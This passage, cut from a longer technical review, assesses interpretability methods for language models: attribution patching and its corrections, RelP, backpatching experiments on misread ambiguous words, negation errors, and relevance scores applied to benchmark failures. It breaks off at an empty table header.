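The remaining error is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L$ bounds how fast the curvature changes along the patch. For example, with $M(a) = a^3$ and a patch from 1 to 3, the real effect is 26, the estimate is 6 and the corrected estimate is 18, with an error of 8. Splitting the patch into two equal steps and correcting each gives $6 + 18 = 24$, which reduces the error to 2. Using $K$ equal steps divides the bound by $K^2$.

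Even after a single correction, the estimate can be far too small when the output is saturated. Suppose the target score is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the patch moves its input from 6 to 0. The score falls by about 0.50. Because the curve is nearly flat at 6, the original estimate is −0.015 and the corrected estimate is −0.059. The reliability score of about 3 is a warning sign, but finding the size of the effect would require a real patch.

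### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the later part of the network responds to the patch. They found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's activation function, measured by its second derivative $f''(z)$, and had almost no correlation with it ($r = 0.04$). Although $f''(z)$ is easy to compute, corrections based on it produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

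The comparison is probably not quite fair to the local explanation. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $a = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(a)\,f''(z) + M''(a)\,f'(z)^2.$$

The activation function's part is $M'(a)f''(z)$, but the paper's formula for the local correction leaves out $M'(a)$. This factor differs in size and sign between neurons, so omitting it could explain part of both the gap and the 750%.

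The paper's median errors for Pythia-410M also suggest that the activation function matters a good deal:

| What the patch replaces | Estimate | With one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole vector in the residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Replacing a neuron's value before its activation function has the same real effect as replacing it after, because the function turns the first replacement into the second. The two estimates differ only in that the one made before the function treats the function as a straight line. Most of the error for neurons therefore comes from this approximation, unless the neurons sampled for the two estimates were very different.

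For whole vectors, all the nonlinear steps come later, so Zhang and Wang's explanation fits. The uncorrected estimate is also worst for these vectors.

The effect of replacing a smaller part of a vector is much easier to estimate. Zhang and Wang used sparse autoencoders to split the vectors at two layers of GPT-2 Small into features, with about 2,500 active features per layer. The uncorrected estimates had correlations above 0.999 with the real effects, probably because each patch changed the vector only slightly. But adding up accurate estimates for many small parts can give a poor estimate for the whole vector, because the sum equals the straight-line estimate for the whole vector.

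### Results by model and their cost

The next table shows the average error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest real effects in each test, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The "names" task is to continue the "Mary and John" sentence with the right name, and the "facts" task is to complete factual statements.

| Model and task | Estimate | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
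|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The correction works well on the names task, except in Pythia-410M, where the patch is too large for a single step and the error more than doubles. It barely helps on the facts task. The names task creates its second prompt by swapping two names, while the facts task inserts a random token, so the type of change may matter more than the subject matter.

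Curvature may not account for all of the error. Integrated gradients, applied here to one head at a time along the path of its patch, should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35, and the Taylor analysis doesn't explain why it didn't fall.

Integrated gradients took too much compute for the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps for each take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. The single correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. But actually patching each head takes only 1,024 forward runs per prompt and gives the exact answer, so a correction is worthwhile only if it handles many components in the same pass.

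Zhang and Wang describe such a shared pass, in which one Hessian-vector product covers all components and each component's correction is computed from its own entries in that product. The corrections therefore include interactions between components. Suppose $M(a,b) = ab$ and both values go from 0 to 1. Replacing either one alone has no effect, but the shared product is $H\delta = (1,1)$, which gives each component a correction of 0.5. The gains in the table suggest that such interactions are often small, but they could matter when the effects of two heads depend on each other.

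### How well the warning works

Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large, so a high score is mainly a reason to check the estimate. A low score is fairly reassuring, since these figures imply that only about 3% of the unflagged estimates were wrong by more than half.

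Checking only the highest estimates can miss important attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, a layer 4 head that detects repeated names has a real effect of 0.765, which ranks 7th among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so someone who verified only the top 20 would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction raised its rank to 12th and its estimate to 0.404, still only about half the real effect.

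### Replacing the gradient with relevance

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference between the two activations but multiply it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the gradient:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = \delta\cdot\rho.$$

Multiplying a component's activation by the coefficient $\rho$ gives the component's relevance. This takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

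For GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP uses only the relevance rules for normalization and activation functions. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, it adds the halving rule for products. It leaves the attention calculation as it is.

These rules use the slope of the line from zero to the current point instead of the slope at that point. For $a^2$, written as $a \times a$, the halving rule gives $\rho = a$. A patch from 1 to 3 has a real effect of 8, and the rule's estimate of 2 is worse than the gradient's 4. A patch from 3 to 1 has a real effect of −8, and the rule's estimate of −6 is better than the gradient's −12. For a patch from 3 to 0, the rule gives the exact effect, −9. RelP is therefore not always more accurate than a Taylor estimate, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

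Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patches on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task. The table gives the correlations for five of their eight models, with attribution patching listed before RelP.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
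| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods were accurate. The most striking improvement was in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. However, a few very bad estimates can bring a correlation down to zero, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching is especially poor at the first feed-forward network. The 0.006 may therefore not mean that attribution patching was equally wrong throughout GPT-2 Large.

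The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, are less encouraging. RelP's scores for the residual stream have a correlation of 0.549 with the real effects, so they account for only about 30% of the variation in those effects. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so scores that were all half the right size would still have a correlation of 1.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to choose sparse-autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These features preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those chosen by ten-step integrated gradients, and RelP used much less computation.

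### Normalization is not the main culprit

Nanda suggested that normalization was a major cause of errors in the residual stream. This was plausible because normalization is nonlinear and a large patch changes its scaling factor.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the idea by removing normalization from GPT-2. They replaced one normalization step at a time with division by a fixed number and trained the model further after each change. The models still predicted text nearly as well. On 480 name prompts in GPT-2 Small, they compared attribution patching with real patches of the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalization didn't make attribution patching more accurate. The average improvement per layer was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), meaning the error was slightly larger than in a model that had the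 same extra training but kept its normalization.

Removing normalization did reduce the average error of direct logit attribution for attention heads, from 49% to zero, because nothing nonlinear remained between a head's direct contribution and the logits. Attribution patching also has to estimate effects through the attention and feed-forward layers in between, which are still nonlinear.

This result makes RelP's success harder to explain. In GPT-2 Small, RelP changes only normalization and activation functions, yet it raised the residual-stream correlation from 0.753 to 0.968. If normalization causes little of the error, most of the gain probably comes from the rule for activation functions. But the extra training may have made other parts of the model more nonlinear, which would hide a benefit from removing normalization. Running RelP on the original model with one rule at a time would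 show which explanation is right.

### A model on which the estimates failed

Attribution patching can be much more reliable for one model than for another built for the same purpose. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They changed the instructions, for example by using synonyms, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text, and compared the estimated and real effects of patching the attention outputs in selected layers.

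The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). That p-value implies about 60 comparisons, which is enough to rule out a correlation near GR00T's but not a weak positive one.

The worst errors in π0.5 came from direction swaps. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the real effects were roughly between −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and were dozens of times too small. Leaving out the direction swaps raised the correlation only to 0.097, so the swaps weren't the only problem.

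The target score was a squared error, which is quadratic, so estimates would be inaccurate even for a perfectly linear model. But Wulff and Cangelosi used this target for both models, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. Numerical precision might contribute, since rounding could matter for estimates as small as 0.0002. Wulff and Cangelosi ran each model at the precision of its released version, whereas Zhang and Wang kept their gradients at 32 bits.

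### Screen, flag and replace

For a single sentence and a few hundred hidden vectors, it is best to skip the estimates and run the real patches. With thousands of components, the evidence supports this procedure:

1. Run both prompts and estimate all the effects with attribution patching or RelP.
2. Flag estimates with a high reliability score, and those so close to zero that the output may be saturated.
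3. Run real patches for the flagged components, for the highest estimates, and for a random sample of the rest.
4. Compare the estimated and real effects in the random sample. If they disagree as badly as in π0.5, don't use the remaining estimates.

Zhang and Wang's version of this procedure applies the second-order correction to the flagged components instead of patching them. In GPT-2 Small, this achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the computation. Real patches are safer for any component that a conclusion depends on, since the correction recovered only part of the layer-4 head's effect and made the Pythia-410M results worse.

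Real patches can also improve the estimates for components that aren't patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. Their method measures a sample of components, some with high estimates and some with low ones, and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. If the errors in the sample are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.20, it adds 0.04. It uses the remaining real patches on the components with the highest estimates.

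This method reduced the average error on neurons in Gemma 2 9B by 17–26%, with 256 real patches per layer, compared with using the same computing time on the highest estimates alone. It also reduced the error in a model with 32 billion parameters. But adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate doesn't change their order (unless one ranks them by absolute size), so the method won't find a component that attribution patching has ranked too low.

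Errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues measured each component's average error on some prompts and used it to reduce the error in estimated average effects on new factual prompts by 75–79%. They project that it takes up to a few thousand prompts for the computation saved to offset the initial measurements, so this correction is of little use for explaining why a model misread one sentence.

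### Untested cases

These experiments cover names, facts, numbers, verb agreement and robot instructions, but not ambiguous words. Changing "steep" to "closed" gives "bank" a different meaning, which may alter what later heads attend to as well as what they copy. That could make the estimates less accurate than for swapped names. Running all 132 patches on a sample of such pairs would test this with little compute.

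Nobody seems to have compared RelP with the second-order correction on the same components. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. They tested the second-order correction only on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The largest model used to test RelP had 7 billion, and RelP's scores agreed with real patches much less closely there than in most of the smaller models.

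## Experiments on words understood in the wrong sense

A language model can answer as if a word had the wrong meaning, even when the prompt contains a clear clue to the right one. In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) proposed that these errors occur because the model resolves the word's meaning correctly, but too late to affect the answer. They tested this by replacing the hidden vector at the misread word.

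### The fishing trip and the ATM

Each prompt contains an ambiguous word, a cue to its meaning and a question. The paper's example is "John is going fishing, so he walks over to the bank", followed by a question about whether he can make an ATM transaction. The cue is "fishing", so the right answer is no, but a model that takes "bank" in its financial sense answers yes. Lepori and colleagues also added up to five distractor sentences, which make the cue harder to use.

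The yes/no questions come in pairs, and the model has to get both right, so random answers score 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The ATM question might be paired with one asking whether John can catch a trout there. Without the second question, a model that answered no to everything would seem to have understood the prompt. When both questions follow the same text, the vector at "bank" is the same for both, so a repair to that vector has to work for both.

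The first of the three datasets contains ambiguous words like "bank". The other two use the same design to test other information that the model has to take from context, including a person's gender. Baseline accuracy was 50% and 49% on two of the datasets. It was 85% on the gender dataset, which left little room for a repair to help.

The main experiments used a model from Google's Gemma 2 family, released in 2024, so their layer numbers and error rates are for a two-year-old model.

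### A race between two steps

Lepori and colleagues call their explanation the LLM Race Conditions Hypothesis, after a type of software bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Here, the first process brings information from "fishing" to the vector at "bank". The second brings information from "bank" to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. Both run through the same layers, and the architecture doesn't make the second wait for the first.

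An example with invented numbers shows how the error arises. A positive number means that the vector at "bank" holds the riverside sense, and a negative number means that it holds the financial sense.

| After layer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense at "bank" | −2 | −1 | +1 | +3 |

Suppose attention at the question copies this value with a weight of 0.8 after layer 10 and 0.2 after layer 15. The question then receives 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, and the model answers that John can use the ATM. By layer 20 the vector clearly holds the right sense, but attention at the question no longer copies it. The model made the same error in the earlier "river bank" calculation because the cue had too little weight, whereas here the cue has enough weight but takes effect too late.

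Lepori and colleagues first looked at when each step happens. Attention from the question to the earlier text peaked in the middle layers, and the answer became readable from the hidden vectors around layer 20. Ablating attention affected the answers only when it was done in the first half of the network. These measurements suggest that the information needed from the earlier text reaches the question by about the middle of the network, so any later change to the vector at "bank" has no effect on the answer.

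This shows that the model must settle the sense of "bank" by a certain layer, but not that it ever settles it too late. A model that always settled the sense by layer 8 could have the same attention peak and the same readable answers. The hypothesis also requires the sense to be settled late on the prompts the model gets wrong, which the replacement experiments test more directly.

### Replacing the vector at "bank"

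Lepori and colleagues made three kinds of replacement, all at the ambiguous word.

The first experiment uses ordinary activation patching to take the vector at "bank" from a version of the prompt without distractors and insert it at the same position in the prompt with distractors. If this corrects the answer, the problem was in that vector and not in how the model handled the question. This result wouldn't show that timing was the problem, because the vector from the shorter prompt could be better at every layer.

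The second, called backpatching, uses only the prompt the model got wrong. The researchers run the prompt once and save the vector at "bank" after a later layer, then run it again and insert the saved vector after an earlier layer. In the invented example, they would save the vector after layer 20 and insert it after layer 10. If the vector's value stayed at +3, the question would receive 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3 and the model would give the right answer. The inserted vector contains nothing from outside the original prompt, so a successful repair means the model had already computed something useful at "bank", but in too late a layer.

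In backpatching, the layers after the insertion process the vector a second time, so the improvement could come from this extra computation rather than from the vector arriving earlier. Frozen backpatching rules this out by holding the inserted vector fixed so those layers don't update it again.

According to an appendix, backpatching improved accuracy on ambiguous words by more than 30% when the researchers chose the two layers separately for each pair of questions. Using the same two layers for every pair never produced a gain that large.

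### How much a search over layers can find

Choosing the layers this way weakens the result, because a pair of questions counts as repaired if any combination of layers gives two correct answers. A model with 40 layers has 780 combinations of a later source and an earlier destination. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of correcting a pair by accident, a search through all of them would succeed for 54% of the wrong pairs. The true figure should be much lower, since neighbouring layers hold similar vectors and the attempts are therefore far from independent. But the example shows why the gain from a search is an upper limit on what a repair with fixed layers would achieve.

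Lepori and colleagues also ran a control that inserted noise instead of a useful vector, and it didn't produce comparable gains. This is good evidence that merely disturbing the vector at "bank" can't explain the repairs, but weaker evidence that the right sense of "bank" explains them, because noise differs from a real vector in many ways. Later layers may ignore noise or respond to it erratically, whereas any realistic vector might push the answers in a consistent direction. A stricter control would insert a late-layer vector for "bank" from a sentence about money. If the timing account is right, this should make answers to the fishing question worse.

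It would also help to choose the layers on half of the prompts and measure the gain on the other half. If the repair still worked, that would show that the sense of a word tends to appear late by a similar number of layers in different prompts, which is more useful to know than that each prompt has some layer that works.

The prompts are also artificial. The distractors were written to interfere, and real text seldom follows an ambiguous word with a yes/no question about it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism for distraction by irrelevant text, called contextual entrainment. This mechanism, rather than a delay at "bank", could cause some of the errors with distractors.

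Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their repair requires knowing in advance which word the model will misread and which layers to use. The repair therefore can't serve as a general fix, but this requirement matters less for diagnosis, where a researcher starts from a known error.

The appendices repeat the experiments on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-2-13b. According to the first version of the paper, Lepori ran the Llama experiments himself at Brown University, so they are a check on a second model family but not an independent replication. Lepori and colleagues published the work in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. No other group seems to have repeated the backpatching experiment on ambiguous words since.

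### Backpatching on other tasks

Researchers have used backpatching more often on multi-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre is?" Biran and colleagues showed in 2024 that it improves accuracy on these questions. The timing explanation is similar. If the model identifies France only in a late layer, the earlier layers that could supply the capital have already run.

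*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) explains the same result differently, proposing that the early layers recall the needed information too weakly and the inserted vector strengthens it. For "bank", the riverside sense would then be present early but weak. Timing and strength are hard to separate with backpatching alone, because a late vector usually differs from an early one in both. Strength could be tested by amplifying the riverside direction already in the early vector. If that corrected the answer, there would be no need to assume that the sense arrived late.

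*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) repeated the repair, applying backpatching up to ten times in a row in models that process images and text. In all but one combination of model and task, accuracy fell after the first application and kept falling. The paper attributes this to the vectors becoming less like those the layers received in training. Even a single backpatch puts a late-layer vector where an early-layer one belongs, so a failed repair may mean only that the earlier layer could not use the vector's format.

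*Back Attention* (2025) builds the idea into the architecture. After a normal run, an added attention step lets a lower layer draw on the vectors from higher layers at all positions. The model then adds the result to the input of its lowest layer and runs again. The attention weights select the positions, so nobody has to identify the misread word in advance. But the attention step needs training, and every answer takes a second run. The paper is about multi-hop reasoning and doesn't show whether the method would help with word senses.

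Later text can also make a repair fail. *When Context Changes* (2026) studied dialogues in which a value changes and the model must give the current one. The researchers took the attention key at the update from a matching dialogue that the model answered correctly and inserted it into one that it got wrong. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, this fixed 93% of failures when the question immediately followed the update. It fixed only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, including a later mention of the old value, came before the question. Replacing the attention query instead fixed 77% and 6%, respectively. Reinserting the model's own values fixed none. A repair at "bank" might similarly succeed in a short prompt and fail in one that later mentions a savings account. A test of the cause should therefore leave the text between the word and the question unchanged.

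### When a familiar meaning competes with a definition

A model can also misread a word because its usual meaning is too strong. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measured this with prompts that give a familiar word a new meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The target answer is "forest" and the distractor is "hospital". A neutral version replaces "doctor" with a word such as "class", which has no strong link to either answer.

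The interference is the amount by which the familiar word reduces the model's preference for the target:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{neutral}} - S_{\text{conflict}}, \qquad S = \log P(\text{target}) - \log P(\text{distractor}).$$

For the "doctor" item in an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, $S$ averaged 16.64 in the neutral versions and was 8.03 in the conflict version, so $\Delta$ was 8.61. The model still strongly preferred "forest". The study therefore measures a pull towards the wrong sense, whether or not it changes the answer.

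The average interference across 176 words, each in four prompt formats, was positive in all 11 models. It ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, so the familiar word reduced the odds of the target against the distractor by a factor of about 4 to 15. Interference averaged 2.66 for words with two established meanings, such as "jaguar" defined as a car.

Wang also measured how strongly each model preferred the distractor when the prompt contained no definition. A stronger preference predicted more interference, except for words redefined as their opposites. The effect was modest. After adjustment for word frequency, model size and other factors, 10 more units of preference were associated with about 1.1 more units of interference. Most of the variation in interference must have other causes, possibly including the timing of the layers.

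The second experiment used activation patching on words redefined as their opposites, such as "small" defined as "big", in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang copied vectors from the neutral prompt to three positions in the conflict prompt: the word being defined, the target word in the definition, and the defined word when it reappears in the question. Wang measured recovery as the normalized patching effect defined earlier, with the neutral prompt as the clean run.

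| Model | Layer | All three positions | Best two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 15 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.05 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 3 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1.06 | 0.87 |

The two best positions were always the defined word and its later use. In three of the models, the chosen layer was 2 or 3. Patching that early is nearly the same as replacing "small" with the neutral word, so the high recovery isn't surprising. The results at layers 12 and 15 are more informative about where the model holds the new meaning.

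Wang's controls use vectors from other items, which is a stronger test than using noise. When all three vectors came from the neutral prompt of a different item, average recovery was between −0.58 and −4.16, and none of 50 random reassignments per model produced a positive average. When only the vector at the target word came from another item, recovery fell in all 142 cases tested. Wang also selected the layer on some items and tested it on others, over 200 random splits, and three positions still outperformed the best two on average in every model. The search in *Racing Thoughts* needs this kind of held-out check.

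The failed patches also show why, as advised earlier, the two logits should be checked separately. In Gemma-2-2B, the successful patch lowered the distractor's logit by 3.72 and raised the target's by 0.17. The patch with a target vector from another item lowered the distractor's logit even more, by 6.02, but also lowered the target's by 8.04. Someone who looked only at the distractor's logit would have concluded that this patch had successfully removed the familiar meaning.

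Wang acknowledges one confound in the comparison. A vector from another item usually belongs to a different target word, so it could fail simply because it represents the wrong answer. Using a vector from an item with the same target word but a different defined word would show whether the vector also has to contain the link between the defined word and the target.

### When "not" arrives in time and still loses

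The experiments on negation fit the timing hypothesis least well. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked why models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". They used 648 pairs of prompts, each with one negated prompt and one without negation. A model is correct on a prompt if it gives that prompt's answer a higher logit than the other prompt's answer, so guessing would score 50%.

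They also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the negation shifts the logit difference in the right direction. Suppose the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" is −3 after "an animal that is indeed an amphibian" and −1 after "an animal that is not an amphibian". The model is sensitive to "not" but still gives the wrong answer, "frog". The table covers six models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its last column gives the accuracy after an intervention on later attention layers.

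| Model | Without negation | With negation | Sensitivity | With negation, later attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The intervention lets a position attend only to itself and the first token, which carries no meaningful information. Zhou and colleagues applied it to every layer from a chosen layer onwards. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network, and starting there barely changed accuracy on prompts without negation. Attention in the later layers was therefore making answers to negated prompts worse.

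In a narrower test on Llama 3.1, blocking attention in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while blocking it around layer 17 improved accuracy. By layer 4, a simple classifier could detect "not" almost perfectly from the model's representation of the negated word. When Zhou and colleagues decoded the attention outputs around layer 14 with the logit lens, "not gas" produced "solid" and "not in Asia" produced "America". They conclude that the model forms the right meaning in the middle layers, but later attention heads override it by promoting words usually associated with the negated concept.

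The evidence for the overruling is stronger than the evidence for the right meaning. Another language model found a word related to the negated meaning in more than 80% of examples, but an example counted if just one of the top ten words at any of nine layers matched. The blocking experiment doesn't depend on such judgements, but its gain is slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen and evaluated on the same prompts. The inflation is much smaller than in *Racing Thoughts* because the same layer is used for all 648 prompts.

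The errors also seem to come from a bias rather than guessing. In checkpoints from OLMo 2's training, accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply and later recovered. The model was already sensitive to negation early in training, so it seems to have learned the shortcut even though it could detect "not".

These results describe an error in which the right information reaches the answer position, but something else then overrides it. The same could happen with "bank". Late attention heads might link "bank" directly to "ATM", whatever sense the vector at "bank" encodes. The results don't refute the timing hypothesis, though. A classifier that detects "not" at layer 4 doesn't show that the model has combined it with "amphibian" by then, and about a third of the negated answers remained wrong even with the best blocking.

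Backpatching can't easily distinguish errors where the riverside sense of "bank" forms too late from errors where a late shortcut overrides it, because making that sense earlier and stronger might correct both. Blocking late attention is a better test, because it should correct errors caused by a shortcut but not those caused by a sense that forms too late. Nobody seems to have tried both interventions on the same errors.

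### Models that get the sense right

Several other experiments examine how context changes a word's vector when the model has no obvious difficulty. They help interpret the errors but don't test what causes them.

Scott and colleagues swapped the vectors at an ambiguous word between two sentences and counted how many of the ten most likely next words then matched those of the other sentence. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap was 23–34% after swaps in early layers, 66–79% in middle layers and 95–97% in late layers. The late-layer figure largely follows from the architecture, so the middle-layer figure is more useful. The middle-layer figure suggests that much of what determines the next word is already in the vector about halfway through the layers, roughly where the deadline in *Racing Thoughts* falls. One of their sentence pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to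 the bank for fishing", can't provide evidence for this because the cue comes after "bank".

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's vector varied across them. Words that carry little information on their own varied more than specific ones such as "Newton". This might help predict which words a model is likely to misread if it misses a cue in the context, but Cho and colleagues don't compare correct and incorrect readings.

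In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) studied sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, such as "The old man the boat". They added one word at a time and recorded how the vectors in RoBERTa moved. The sequence of movements distinguished these sentences from unambiguous controls almost perfectly. RoBERTa can revise the vector at "man" when "boat" arrives, but a GPT-style model has to make any correction at a later position.

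*Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each word several fixed sense vectors and uses the context to set a positive or negative weight for each. In a financial context, the river sense of "bank" got a weight of −0.50, so the model subtracted that sense. The output is a weighted sum of the senses, so each sense's share of a logit is exact. If the model misread a word, one could see directly which sense had the wrong weight. But the signed weights gave no advantage in a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. They also don't explain why the layers that compute them missed a cue.

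### From a wrong answer to its cause

The experiments support a sequence of four checks for a single error. For the fishing prompt, they would look like this.

1. **Is the riverside sense present at "bank"?** Decode the vector there after every layer, and compare it with the vectors from an unambiguous river sentence and an unambiguous money sentence. The sense test from Sparse Readout Prism or a Patchscopes prompt could do the decoding, but both need validation on prompts that the model gets wrong. If the cue comes after the ambiguous word, look at the positions after the cue instead.
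2. **At which layer does it appear?** Find the first layer after which the riverside sense stays ahead. Do the same for similar prompts that the model answers correctly. The timing hypothesis predicts a later layer for the errors.
3. **Does the answer position draw on it in time?** Block attention from the question to "bank" from layer 1 onwards, then from layer 2 onwards, and so on. The deadline is the starting layer from which blocking no longer changes the target score. Information can also travel through other words, so block the positions between "bank" and the question as well if the result is unclear.
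4. **Does replacing the vector correct the answer?** Insert the late vector at "bank" before the deadline, using layers chosen on other prompts. Repeat this with a "bank" vector from a money sentence and with the original vector. Check both questions in the pair, and both logits for each question.

The results should differ depending on the cause of the error. If the riverside sense never appears, backpatching has nothing useful to move, but a vector from a prompt without distractors may still work. If the sense appears after the deadline and frozen backpatching corrects the answer, the timing hypothesis is the best explanation. If it appears well before the deadline and the answer is still wrong, the next step is to block late attention at the end of the question, as Zhou and colleagues did, and an improvement would suggest a shortcut.

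No published experiment has applied all four checks to the same set of misread words. *Racing Thoughts* comes closest, but its gain of more than 30% depends on choosing layers separately for each pair of questions. The most useful addition would be the second check, which compares prompts the model answers correctly with prompts it answers incorrectly. Without that comparison, the cause of the error remains unclear, because a vector from a later layer can correct an answer even when the model didn't work out the word's meaning too late.

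## Scores applied to failures on standard benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026) uses relevance scores to look for the causes of errors that models made on ordinary benchmarks. In contrast, researchers wrote the prompts about fishing and banks to provoke one particular error.

For each error, the target score is the logit of the wrong token the model wrote minus the logit of a token that would have made the answer correct. AttnLRP, with its rules unchanged, then assigns each word and hidden vector a relevance, which is positive if the word or vector favoured the error and negative if it favoured the correction. For example, if a prompt forbids commas and the model is about to write one, the word "commas" should have a clearly negative relevance.

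### From 926 failures to 196

Qwen3-4B produced the failures on GAIA2, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B produced the others. The numbers of usable cases are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | No correcting token found | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 55 | 67% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step work with tools | 300 | 51 | 68% | 12,374 |
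| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 37 | 38% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 53 | 37% | 169 |

The researchers used four other language models to propose the token at which each answer first went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, the proposals of at least two models were exactly the same token in 56–74% of cases and within three positions of each other in 87–89%. Exact agreement matters because each position has its own logits, so a token two places earlier would have different scores.

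The researchers then searched the model's ten most likely alternatives for a token that led to a correct answer when inserted. If none did, they tried a larger model's candidates, and if those also failed, they chose a token by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the correcting token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

The remaining 196 cases are mainly errors that a single different token would have fixed. They mostly exclude errors that build up over many steps or come from an ability the model lacks, which may well be harder to explain. For 12 cases, the researchers tried three other correcting tokens each. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same, so the exact choice of correcting token seems fairly unimportant, at least for cases that have one.

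### How often the scores gave an explanation

Two people sorted the cases into those where the token scores showed the cause of the failure, those where only a graph of the hidden vectors did, and those where neither helped. Token scores were enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. An appendix covers 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, and token scores were enough in 34 (60%). The appendix describes the 57 as all the usable cases from these three benchmarks, but the percentages above imply about 145.

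The check on how often the two people agreed gives a further count. "Explained" here means explained by either token scores or the graph.

| Benchmark | Cases | Explained | Agreement on outcome | Agreement on type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
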